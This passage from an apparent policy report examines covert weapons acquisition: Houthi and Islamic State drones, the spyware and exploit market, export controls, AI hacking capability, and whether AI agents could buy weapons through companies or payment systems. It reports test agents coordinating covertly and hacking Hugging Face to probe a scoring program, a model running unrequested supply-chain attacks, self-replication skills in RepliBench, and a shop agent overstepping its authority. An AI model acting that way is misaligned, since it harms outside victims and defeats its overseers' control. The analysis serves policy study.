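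The Islamic State largely avoided the problem by buying drones that already worked. The manufacturer had already solved the difficult task of keeping a small aircraft steady in the air, so the group's engineers only had to add weapons and teach people to fly the drones. A hobby drone from 2016 was much easier to fly than the remote-controlled helicopters that Aum bought for spraying in the early 1990s but crashed in trials.

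### How outsiders found out

Employees, defectors and informers exposed much of the nuclear work in Iraq and Libya. They knew what the equipment was for, which is often hard to work out from the equipment alone. For example, an Iraqi engineer could tell American officials which buildings mattered. The pilots who bombed one of those buildings had no way of knowing that it was important.

Seized shipments were more important in Libya and Yemen. The United States and its allies intercepted at least 19 weapons shipments to Yemen between 2015 and 2025, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Houthi Explainer*. In June 2025 Yemeni forces seized a vessel carrying about 750 tons of weapons and supplies. The Jerusalem Post reported that parts from the vessel were linked to at least a dozen weapon systems, including ten types of missile, and that some of the electronics were less than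 two years old. Business Today's *How Chinese parts are helping Houthis build weapons inside Yemen*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the finds in Aden began when Yemeni authorities seized a container after a tip from American intelligence.

Luck and outside events have also played a large part. Yemeni customs officers found more contraband in 2025 partly because air strikes had damaged the Houthi port of Hodeida, diverting ships to government-held Aden. More seizures may therefore mean that officers are checking more cargo, not that the Houthis are importing more.

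Investigators also recognised that Yemenis had assembled some missiles and drones because the workmanship was worse than on earlier, Iranian-made ones. The Century Foundation's researchers used satellite data to measure light at night over six sites in northern Yemen that probably make or store weapons. At the relatively isolated sites, the light increased from 2020, most sharply between 2023 and 2025, matching the timing of the seizures of parts. This supports the other evidence but could not establish much alone, because the light doesn't show whether people there are making missiles or something harmless.

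The Islamic State, Aum and the Houthis also exposed themselves by using their weapons. A crashed drone or a victim in hospital gives investigators something to examine, but by then it is too late to prevent the attack. A state that wants a bomb as a deterrent may keep it hidden for years, leaving investigators without such evidence.

All these comparisons leave out programmes that nobody has discovered, so we cannot say what share of secret makers get caught, or whether failures are as common as they seem. Incompetent makers may also be easier to find. Aum's plant alerted its neighbours by leaking, which a better plant might not have done.

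Two state programmes suggest that judging secret weapons work by its known failures could be misleading. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that they had existed. American and Soviet intelligence had found signs in 1977 that South Africa was preparing a test, but it still finished the bombs. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them. Western governments had been suspicious since an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but understood the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. A large workforce makes a leak more likely, but a state that watches its people closely can prevent one for a long time.

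The same problem affects the count of Houthi shipments. The group has fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but seizures during the war had turned up only five motors for such missiles, all from one shipment in January 2024. Either the Houthis brought in most of the important parts without being noticed, or they made more of the parts themselves than investigators realised.

### Drones launched from inside enemy territory

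A state can make a weapon openly and hide only its delivery. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* describes how some attackers in 2025 launched drones from within an adversary's territory to strike strategic targets or kill senior officers, but it does not name the countries. The two best-known operations of this kind were Ukraine's and Israel's, both in June.

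On 1 June Ukraine's security service attacked long-range bomber bases with drones launched from lorries deep inside Russia. Russia's defence ministry acknowledged attacks on airfields in five regions and aircraft fires at two. Satellite images showed about a dozen wrecked aircraft. Ukraine claimed to have used 117 drones, prepared for 18 months and hit 41 aircraft. American officials told reporters that about 20 had been hit and about 10 destroyed. Ukraine also said that software could guide drones that lost contact with their operators, but outsiders have not been able to check how much the software did.

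When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, released video of what it said were agents and drones operating inside Iran. Israeli officials told journalists that agents had secretly set up a drone base near Tehran. Iranian authorities later announced that they had found drone workshops and arrested people for working with Israel. Both sides therefore agree that Israel ran a secret drone operation inside Iran. The number of drones, the damage they caused and the places where agents assembled them remain unconfirmed. Both governments had reason to exaggerate the agents' role, Israel to make them look capable and Iran to blame them for what its air defences failed to stop.

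Ukraine makes drones lawfully at home, so its operation was not covert manufacture. If the Iranian reports are right, Israel's agents came closer to covert manufacture by secretly assembling weapons inside Iran. A government with money, trained staff and months to prepare organised each operation, so neither proves that a small group could do the same. But they do show that air defences and border controls can miss small weapons that travel as freight.

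### How far autonomous weapons have reached armed groups

Many armed groups have now attacked with drones, including the Houthis, the Islamic State, drug gangs in Mexico, rebels in Myanmar and jihadists in the Sahel. In most of these attacks, a person watches through the drone's camera and chooses what to hit. The Houthis' long-range attack drones can fly without a pilot, but they generally head for coordinates that somebody entered before launch. Drones used in either way don't select their own targets, so they aren't autonomous weapons.

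No public investigation appears to have confirmed that an armed group has used a weapon that clearly meets the definition. Even the disputed Kargu-2 attack in Libya, if it happened as some analysts believe, was carried out by forces allied with the UN-recognised government. The Iranian Type 358, a missile the Houthis have used to shoot down American Reaper drones, may be the hardest case to classify. Weapons analysts say it circles an area until its sensors detect an aircraft. Whether that counts as selecting a target depends on what the crew identified before firing, which outsiders rarely know.

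Warnings that armed groups could obtain autonomous weapons are much more common than confirmed cases. *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (2018), from the Geneva security institute GCSP, argued that governments had concentrated on states and neglected armed groups. It recommended new export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The UN human rights office and the ICRC gave similar warnings in 2026. The risk is plausible because armies in Ukraine already use small electronic units that keep a drone on its target after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. A person still picks the target, but an armed group could buy or capture these units.

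Armed groups may also learn from each other. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen reported in 2025 that the Houthis had trained members of al-Shabaab, a Somali jihadist group, to make bombs and work with drones. One detained Somali said that two Houthi engineers, whom he named, had travelled to Somalia to teach, and that he had helped almost 400 Somalis go to Yemen for training. The panel thought al-Shabaab could use drones to watch its enemies but was still trying to develop the ability to attack with them. The Century Foundation's *From Spoke to Hub* is more cautious. It finds "little evidence" that Houthi drones or manufacturing knowledge had passed to the groups the Houthis are cultivating, but adds that such transfers often become visible only afterwards.

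There is better evidence of trade in simpler weapons. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the smuggling of small arms from Yemen to the Islamic State's branch in Somalia between 2015 and 2022. A route used to smuggle rifles could later carry drone parts, but a group would still need people who knew how to use those parts.

### Do cheap drones make the old lessons obsolete?

Some analysts think the older cases are a poor guide to the present. Iraq needed thousands of workers and specialised factories, while the Islamic State could buy most of a drone from a shop. Bloomberg's reporters found that a Chinese online marketplace sells much of what the Houthis need for one model of attack drone. SIPRI notes that no binding international agreement deals specifically with armed drones and that existing regimes cover only parts of the problem. These analysts think sellers can no longer recognise dangerous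 customers, so the main check on secret weapons-making has gone.

Sceptics reply that an attacker needs more than an aircraft. Stratfor's *When Drones Attack* argued that the difficulty of getting or making munitions would limit terrorist drone attacks, and the Islamic State had the advantage of a war zone full of military explosives. An article from the Stimson Center goes further, arguing that the Houthis depend on imports at every level, from guidance systems to basic wiring, and cannot sustain a missile campaign without a steady supply.

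Events so far have not supported that prediction. Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia increased sharply in autumn 2026, and one on Riyadh's main airport in October killed 13 people. The group may have been using up stocks. Researchers at King's College London estimated that Saudi defences intercepted 85% to 90% of the missiles. Air strikes have not ended production either. UN experts judged in 2025 that the strikes had depleted stocks and killed technical staff but left the Houthis with enough capability and expertise, according to The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis Attack Capabilities*.

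The older lessons seem to hold for long-range missiles and for large numbers of weapons. The Houthis needed a state sponsor, foreign teachers, years of practice and their own territory, and they still import critical parts. The critics are largely right about small numbers of short-range drones. A group can order the parts without attracting attention, and the skills it needs are much easier to learn. It would still have difficulty getting explosives and finding people willing to help, but export controls on parts probably wouldn't stop it.

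The UN Security Council is now testing how far it can control ordinary parts. In November 2025 it required the Yemen panel to report on the flow of dual-use components, according to a United Nations account of the meeting. Arab News' *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile* reports that, a year later, the council set out its intention to decide by 11 January 2027 what states must do to stop items listed by the panel from reaching the Houthis.

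A short list of specialised missile parts would be fairly easy to enforce because they have few legitimate buyers. Adding motors, batteries and industrial chemicals would cover more of what goes into a drone, but also goods that Yemeni farmers and factories need. Inspection is also limited, because UN inspectors in Djibouti can examine commercial cargo bound for Houthi ports but cannot seize it. A UN spokesperson told Bloomberg that Chinese dual-use goods were outside the inspectors' mandate.

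## Are cyber weapons bought or made, and what does AI change?

A cyber weapon is software, or secret access to a computer, that lets an attacker spy on a target or damage its systems. The major powers make many of their own. Most other governments buy them, because the specialists who can make them are scarce. AI models can now do part of the specialists' work, so making a cyber weapon is becoming realistic for more acquirers.

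### What is for sale

Many attacks depend on a flaw in ordinary software. A *zero-day* is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and an *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Breaking into a modern phone usually takes a chain of several exploits. The most valuable chains are "zero-click", which work without the phone's owner opening a link or doing anything else. Researchers who find flaws can sell them to brokers. According to SecurityWeek, brokers typically resell the flaws to governments or private organisations without telling the software's maker, so its other users remain exposed.

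A government that cannot use a bare exploit can buy finished spyware, such as Pegasus from the Israeli company NSO Group. The vendor supplies the exploits, the program that copies messages from the phone, and technical support. It also has to replace the exploits as Apple and Google fix the flaws they use, so the buyer continues to depend on the vendor.

A third option is to hire hackers. American prosecutors said in 2025 that Anxun, a Chinese company also called i-Soon, charged Chinese government agencies about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

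British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools or services, according to *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). A 2026 study of middlemen, part of the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* series, notes that many countries buy partly because they lack the skills at home. Armed groups and criminals buy too. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Indo-Pacific Could Shape Control of the Growing Spyware Market* says that groups linked to the Islamic State and Mexican cartels have used commercial tools for surveillance.

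The best public count of sellers is in *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), an earlier report from the same series. It identified 561 participants in the spyware market in 46 countries between 1992 and 2024, most of them investors, individuals, suppliers and other businesses connected to the vendors. The first edition listed 49 vendors up to 2023 and the update added four, so just over 50 vendors are known.

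Middlemen make the market harder to follow. Graham and colleagues found ten resellers in Mexico alone. These resellers sold Pegasus to government buyers under contracts that appear to have disguised both the product and its maker. Panagiotopoulos (2026) reports in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* that some middlemen have also arranged sales that regional export controls would otherwise have prevented.

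### What buyers pay

Most of the well-known prices for exploits are offers, and outsiders don't know whether brokers ever paid them. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) separates documented payments from brokers' price lists and asking prices on criminal forums. The table adds offers reported by SecurityWeek and ForkLog, and Apple's reward for researchers who report flaws to it, which Schneier discusses in *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025).

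| What was sold or wanted | Price | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking one iPhone for the FBI after the 2015 San Bernardino shooting | $900,000 | Payment, from press reports | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| Hacking Team's spyware for Sudan | €960,000 | Leaked invoice | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| Mexico's purchases from NSO | $61 million in total | Government disclosure | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
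| Zero-click iPhone exploit chain | Up to $7 million | Offer by Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai | ForkLog |
| Phone exploits | Up to $20 million | Offer by Operation Zero, a Russian broker | SecurityWeek |
| Zero-click exploit, reported to Apple | Up to $2 million | Reward from the software's maker | Schneier |
| Exploit for a common brand of firewall | $30,000 | Asking price on a forum | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |

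Sellers of hacking tools can receive much less than they are offered. Peter Williams, an executive at an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing at least eight of his employer's hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker, which the US Treasury later named as Operation Zero. The contracts promised him millions of dollars, but he received about $1.3 million. The broker acquired tools made for the American government and its allies without having to find the software flaws they exploit.

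Prices for phone exploits have risen partly because Apple and Google now update their software faster, so each exploit works for a shorter time. Flaws in firewalls and other devices at the edge of a company's network sell for much less, according to TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which compares brokers' price lists from early 2026. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that a flaw is worth only what a buyer expects to gain by using it.

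### Export controls that almost caught the defenders

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added entries on "intrusion software" to their control lists. The term means software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and to extract or change data or make the computer run instructions supplied from outside. The entries control the systems that create, deliver or command this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

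Security researchers objected that the wording also covered their work. Someone who finds a flaw has to explain it to the software's maker, often in another country, and the explanation may include a working exploit. When the Commerce Department proposed American rules in 2015, companies warned that they might need thousands of licences to share such information, even among their own staff. The department withdrew the proposal. In 2017 Wassenaar's members excluded technology exchanged to disclose flaws or respond to attacks from the controls, and narrowed the entry on control systems.

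The revised entries fit a spyware vendor better than an AI model. Developers design a general-purpose model for many tasks, so it is hard to call it "specially designed" to produce intrusion software, even if it is good at doing so. This may be one reason American officials restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 through a letter to a single company rather than through these entries.

### Punishing the vendors

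The United States put NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, on its export blacklist in 2021. American companies need a licence to supply them, but the blacklist does not stop Americans from investing in them. In early 2025 an American firm, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru. Graham and colleagues found that the number of American investors in their sample rose from 11 to 31 in a year, making the United States the largest source of investors.

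Courts and other governments have added to the pressure. In 2025 an American jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $168 million for attacking its users. The judge later cut this to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. In March 2026 the European Union sanctioned two Chinese firms, including Anxun, and an Iranian one, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Cybersécurité* (2026). The sanctions freeze the firms' assets in the EU.

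A commentary in Lawfare argues that punishing bad behaviour has shaped the market more than voluntary standards are likely to. The American investments suggest that punishment still has large gaps, and sanctions matter less to a company like Anxun, whose main customers are at home.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on voluntary standards for the market. It has produced one text for governments and one for companies.

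*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) now has 27 signatories. They commit to considering the risk of internal repression when they license exports, and to limiting each licence to a specific user and a lawful purpose. When they use hacking tools themselves, they should record the authorisation and have the use independently reviewed. They should also set out how they decide what to do with flaws they discover, and discourage government hackers from selling their skills irresponsibly after they leave. The code is not binding, and many of its practices begin with "exploring opportunities".

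The guidelines for companies came on 11 November 2026. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that under them, firms that develop, sell or finance hacking tools should vet customers, build in safeguards, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. The guidelines set no penalties. Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, but only 14 governments adopted the guidelines. Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware* lists them as Austria, the Bahamas, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Fifteen signatories of the states' code, including Greece, did not adopt the guidelines.

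Human rights groups think the guidelines fall short, according to Starks (2026) in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur, told Panagiotopoulos that the process anticipates and even encourages more use of spyware. Israel and India, where many vendors are based, do not take part. A Ukrainian study cited in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) found little evidence that any signatory of the states' code had changed its behaviour.

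Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs is more positive. She says that drafting the code made several governments debate their use of these tools for the first time. The signatories also include some of the market's most important customers, and vendors may change their behaviour to keep government contracts. Signatories do not have that influence over an acquirer that makes its own tools. The process covers only commercial tools, though another Lawfare article argues that it should also cover tools that states develop.

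According to the states' code, AI is expected to make hacking tools more widely available and harder to monitor. In November the organisers of the process gave AI and automation as reasons to continue the work, according to Computertrends' *Británie a Francie představily první pravidla pro firmy obchodující s hackerskými nástroji*.

### What AI models can do without a hacking team

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network to measure whether a model could carry out a whole attack alone. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that a human expert would need well over ten hours to complete it.

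In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. It matters more that two companies had models that could finish.

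The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one because nobody was defending it and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The results are therefore better evidence about small, poorly defended networks than about those of a bank or a defence ministry.

AI also helps attackers who have no zero-days. When a company publishes a security patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed it. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) says the most capable models help attackers turn new patches into working exploits within hours, and agents then attack many organisations at once. The law firm bases part of this on recent incidents but does not name them. If this becomes common, an acquirer could get a steady supply of exploits from public information without using a broker.

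### Is $20,000 the new price of a zero-day?

In April 2026 Anthropic reported using Mythos Preview to search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws, including one that was 27 years old. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, though Anthropic noted that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

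Crowdfense's $7 million is far higher than these figures, but it buys something different. The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The broker wants a chain of exploits that reliably takes over a phone without the owner noticing. Its price also covers exclusivity, since a flaw that several people know about will soon be repaired, and the seller's years of training and failed searches.

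Anthropic's figure covers the cost of running the model, but not of training it or paying the experts who set up the search and checked the results. Anthropic also had unrestricted access to a model that few outsiders could use. A fair comparison would need the full cost of producing the same exploit by both methods, and no one has published that.

The gap is probably smallest for exploits against ordinary business software and firewalls, where prices were already low. AI may make these exploits so cheap to develop that few acquirers bother to buy them. A government that wants silent access to an up-to-date iPhone will probably still go to a vendor for now, because it also needs the program that collects the data and someone to replace the exploits when Apple fixes the flaws.

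### Selling the model but withholding the weapon

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability under its own Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level. Seven months earlier it had treated a model as "High", the level below, for the first time.

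OpenAI released Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of approved testers can use Astra's full cyber functions. The company plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic had divided access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in much the same way in June.

This resembles a licensed arms sale, with the advantage that the developer can cut off a customer later. But the same company rates the product, sets the rules and chooses the customers, and it makes money from wider access. The arrangement also depends on keeping the model weights secret, since anyone who stole them could run the model without its external filters.

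Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that a system able to generate zero-day exploits is a "weaponized capability" whatever its developer intended, because intent is hard to prove and waiting for proof of misuse does not prevent the misuse. Their definition would be a sensible way to choose which models need testing and restricted access. It is too broad a basis for a ban, because it covers the models that software companies use to find and repair their own flaws.

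### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Vetting customers does not prevent AI agents from attacking targets that no customer chose. In one such attack, on 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

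OpenAI published a technical report in August, alongside a brief investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

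OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. The incident is strong evidence that agents able to hack can attack targets their developer did not choose, and can cooperate to do it. It is much weaker evidence about agents that do ordinary office work and haven't been told to attack anything. If METR is right about their aim, the agents were trying to get a better result on a test, not to build up a military capability or keep control of the systems they had broken into.

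A later simulation suggests that the behaviour was not a single accident. In September AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside the limits of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks reach victims through software they get from someone else. No real system was at risk, and the filters might have stopped some of the attacks. But the more capable model exceeded its instructions more often, which is worrying if other models follow the same pattern.

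Governments are only starting to prepare for such cases. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI are working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, and the government wants a way to report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

### Could defenders gain more than attackers?

When defenders repair a flaw, nobody can sell it or use it against an updated system. In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that repaired 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. In a 2025 competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task.

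Optimists expect defenders to win in the long run. A software maker has the source code, can search it before release and can often get a new AI model before attackers do. A well-maintained program may also have a limited number of serious flaws, so repeated searches could find most of them. If so, brokers' stocks of zero-days would lose much of their value, and an acquirer would have to search harder for each new one.

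The main objection is that finding a flaw is faster than getting rid of it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws it had found still had no fix. Small teams of volunteers maintain much of the world's widely used software, and hospitals and factories may use machines for years without updating them. A published fix can also help attackers by revealing the flaw in machines that haven't been updated.

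The record of real attacks does not yet show which side is gaining. Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 and, for the first time, linked more of them to spyware vendors than to state hackers, according to The Daily Perspective's *The Spyware Economy Has Outpaced State Hackers. That Should Worry Everyone* (2026). But those figures predate the AI models of 2026 and include only detected attacks.

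The argument that AI helps defenders more is stronger for browsers and phones, because their makers have money, skilled staff and a way to update most devices within weeks. For old equipment in a water plant or a small hospital, AI probably helps attackers more, at least until someone replaces it. An armed group that could never afford an iPhone exploit may settle for attacking those targets.

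## Could an AI system buy weapons, or have people buy them for it?

An AI agent with a payment card and a delivery address can order drone motors from an online shop much as a person can. It cannot buy a guided missile that way, because the companies and governments involved in a licensed arms sale want to know who the buyer is. An agent's chances of completing a purchase depend largely on how many steps require a real person or a registered company.

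| What the buyer needs | What an AI agent can do | What it needs a person or company for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Sell goods or services online, and make payments if someone gives it access | Owning the money and opening a bank account | Banks, payment firms, cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Legal identity | Fill in forms | Being a party to the contract | Company registries, sellers |
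| Account with the seller | Register and place orders | Standing behind the account if the seller asks who the customer is | Sellers |
| Delivery address | Enter one | Receiving and storing the goods | Carriers, customs officers |
| Licence, for controlled arms | Draft the application | Applying, and answering officials' questions | Licensing officials |
| End-user certificate | Draft the text | Signing it and answering for the promise | Licensing officials, embassy staff |

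A camera or a battery needs only the first four. A controlled weapon may need all six, and the last two are the hardest for software to supply. For example, an American company that wants to export arms must have an "empowered official" sign its licence applications. The official must be an employee with the authority to ask about any part of the deal and to refuse to sign without being penalised.

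### Who owns what an AI system buys?

Only legal persons can own property or be bound by a contract. Human beings and legally recognised organisations, such as companies and states, are legal persons, but AI systems are not. Software can still form a contract, even if no human reviews it, under a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted. The contract can be valid, but it binds the person or firm using the software. If an AI agent orders a hundred motors with its user's card, the user has therefore bought them, even if the user never wanted them.

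At least nine US state legislatures have considered or passed laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved another in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. The article calls such laws premature because they close the question permanently while research continues.

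The Ohio Legislature's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill that has not become law, would bar AI systems from owning or controlling land, financial accounts or digital assets, and from serving as a company's director or manager. Any assets associated with an AI system would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, according to the legislature's analysis. If an AI system acquired drones, this would help a court decide who was responsible for them, but only after someone had discovered them.

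Software can hold the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet, which lets it spend what is in the wallet even if someone else owns the money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media, though its human creator looked after the wallet.

### Can software run a company?

Companies are legal persons, so an AI system might get most of what it needs by controlling one. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already allows this. His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they like in a private contract called an operating agreement. In a short version on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), he points out that American statutes don't require an LLC to be conventional.

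Bayern (2019) argues in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that a founder could put software in control of a company in four steps. The founder forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software determines, transfers the software and any machines it needs to the company, and then resigns. The company can still own property, sign contracts and go to court, but no human inside it makes the decisions. The software could be as simple as a program that holds money until both sides of a deal have done their part.

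Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, objects mainly to the last step. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so he thinks a company without members stops being an LLC. He also doubts that judges would accept a result that legislators never intended. Bayern replies that a definition does not override a statute's operative rules, and that New York's own law lets a company continue for a time after it loses its last member. If courts did insist on members, he adds, the founder could keep some but give them almost no power to overrule the software. Only one state would have to accept the arrangement, because the others normally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

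No court appears to have ruled on such a company. Bayern makes a good case about the wording of the statutes, but judges can depart from a literal reading when it produces something alarming, and a legislature could settle the question with a short amendment. Ordinary corporations leave less room for such an arrangement, since Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires their directors to be human.

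In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki accepts that Bayern's method works and finds it frightening. LoPucki argues that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. A company would also give the software an identity, so it could trade and build up wealth without anyone realising that no human was in charge.

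Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that letting AI systems run companies could make the systems easier to control. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would manage but identifiable humans would have to own. The law would recognise an A-corp's contract or payment only if it carried the company's digital certificate, which investigators could trace to the owners. The AI managers would also have a reason to obey the law, because fines would take away money and computing power they need for their goals.

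The certificate would help a seller find out which human is behind an order. It would be less useful against an AI system with hostile aims, which could avoid registering an A-corp or use a lawful one to build up resources. An A-corp or Bayern's LLC might give a buyer a legal identity, but neither would help much with buying licensed arms, since both would face the same export rules as any other company.

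### Banks and the hidden owners of companies

A company that wants to pay by bank transfer must first pass the bank's identity checks. American banks must collect an individual customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. For most companies, they must also identify anyone who owns at least 25% and one individual with significant responsibility for running the business. A company run entirely by software could not truthfully name that individual. These "know your customer" rules exist to stop money laundering and fraud, but they also make it harder for an AI system to use a bank without human help. Arbel and colleagues want similar rules for AI agents, so that every action an agent takes can be traced to a person.

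Governments know less than banks do about who controls companies. LoPucki complained in 2018 that American authorities could not tell who controlled the companies they registered. Congress tried to fix this in 2021 by ordering most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, and reporting began in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report, which makes much of LoPucki's complaint valid again. Britain, by contrast, began requiring company directors and controlling owners to verify their identity in November 2025.

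Ordinary sellers rarely ask about any of this. A camera shop wants to know that the payment is good, and the bank that issued the card has already checked the cardholder. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard each announced a system that lets an AI agent pay with its user's card. If the agent misuses the card, the bank's records identify the user, who may not have known about the purchase.

### An AI agent runs a shop

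In the best-known test of an AI agent in business, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the model that it was "the owner of a vending machine", although it legally owned nothing, and that it had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

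In the first phase, Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, such as Dutch specialty foods, and set prices. It also lost money, selling metal cubes at a loss and turning down $100 for a product worth $15. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that Claudius consistently refused requests for illegal or sensitive products.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second AI agent as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and it rarely lost money in a week any more. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer helped a great deal, more than adding the chief executive did. Discounts fell by about 80% after the chief executive was added, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as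 it refused them.

Claudius could compare suppliers on the web in the second phase, but Anthropic did not let it pay them. A human checked every purchase, and people delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. The limit on payment was a design choice that another developer could leave out. The need for people to do the physical work is harder to remove, because software cannot sign for a parcel or carry it indoors.

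The agents were also poor judges of the law and of people. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. Claudius tried to hire a security guard, which it had no authority to do, at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. Staff convinced it, without evidence, that a colleague had been elected its chief executive. A fraudster selling weapons that do not exist, or an undercover police officer posing as a dealer, could easily fool such an agent.

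These weaknesses are a poor guide to current models, because Claudius ran on models from 2025 and Anthropic has since released much more capable ones. The company blames many of the mistakes on training that makes models eager to please, and developers can change that training. The experiment also cannot show whether an AI system would buy things for its own purposes, because people had told Claudius to run the shop.

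### Tests of money and identity

AISI has tested more directly whether AI models could support themselves. Its RepliBench tests measure skills a model would need for *self-replication*, or copying itself onto other computers without permission. These include getting money, renting computing power, and passing the identity checks that banks and other financial firms use.

On 11 of the 20 RepliBench tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power. They had more trouble copying themselves onto the new machines and keeping access to them.

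The tasks were simplified versions of the real ones, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. A real attempt would also require several successes in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. But the scores rose quickly, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

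AI agents are also gaining easier access to money. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions, such as moving cryptocurrency, as well as read and analyse data. AISI did not check whether each tool worked as its publisher claimed. Most users probably want these tools for ordinary trading, but an agent with access to one can make payments without a person approving each one.

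### When a test reached real people

The British government said in its press release for the Trends Report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour", but that changed in July 2026.

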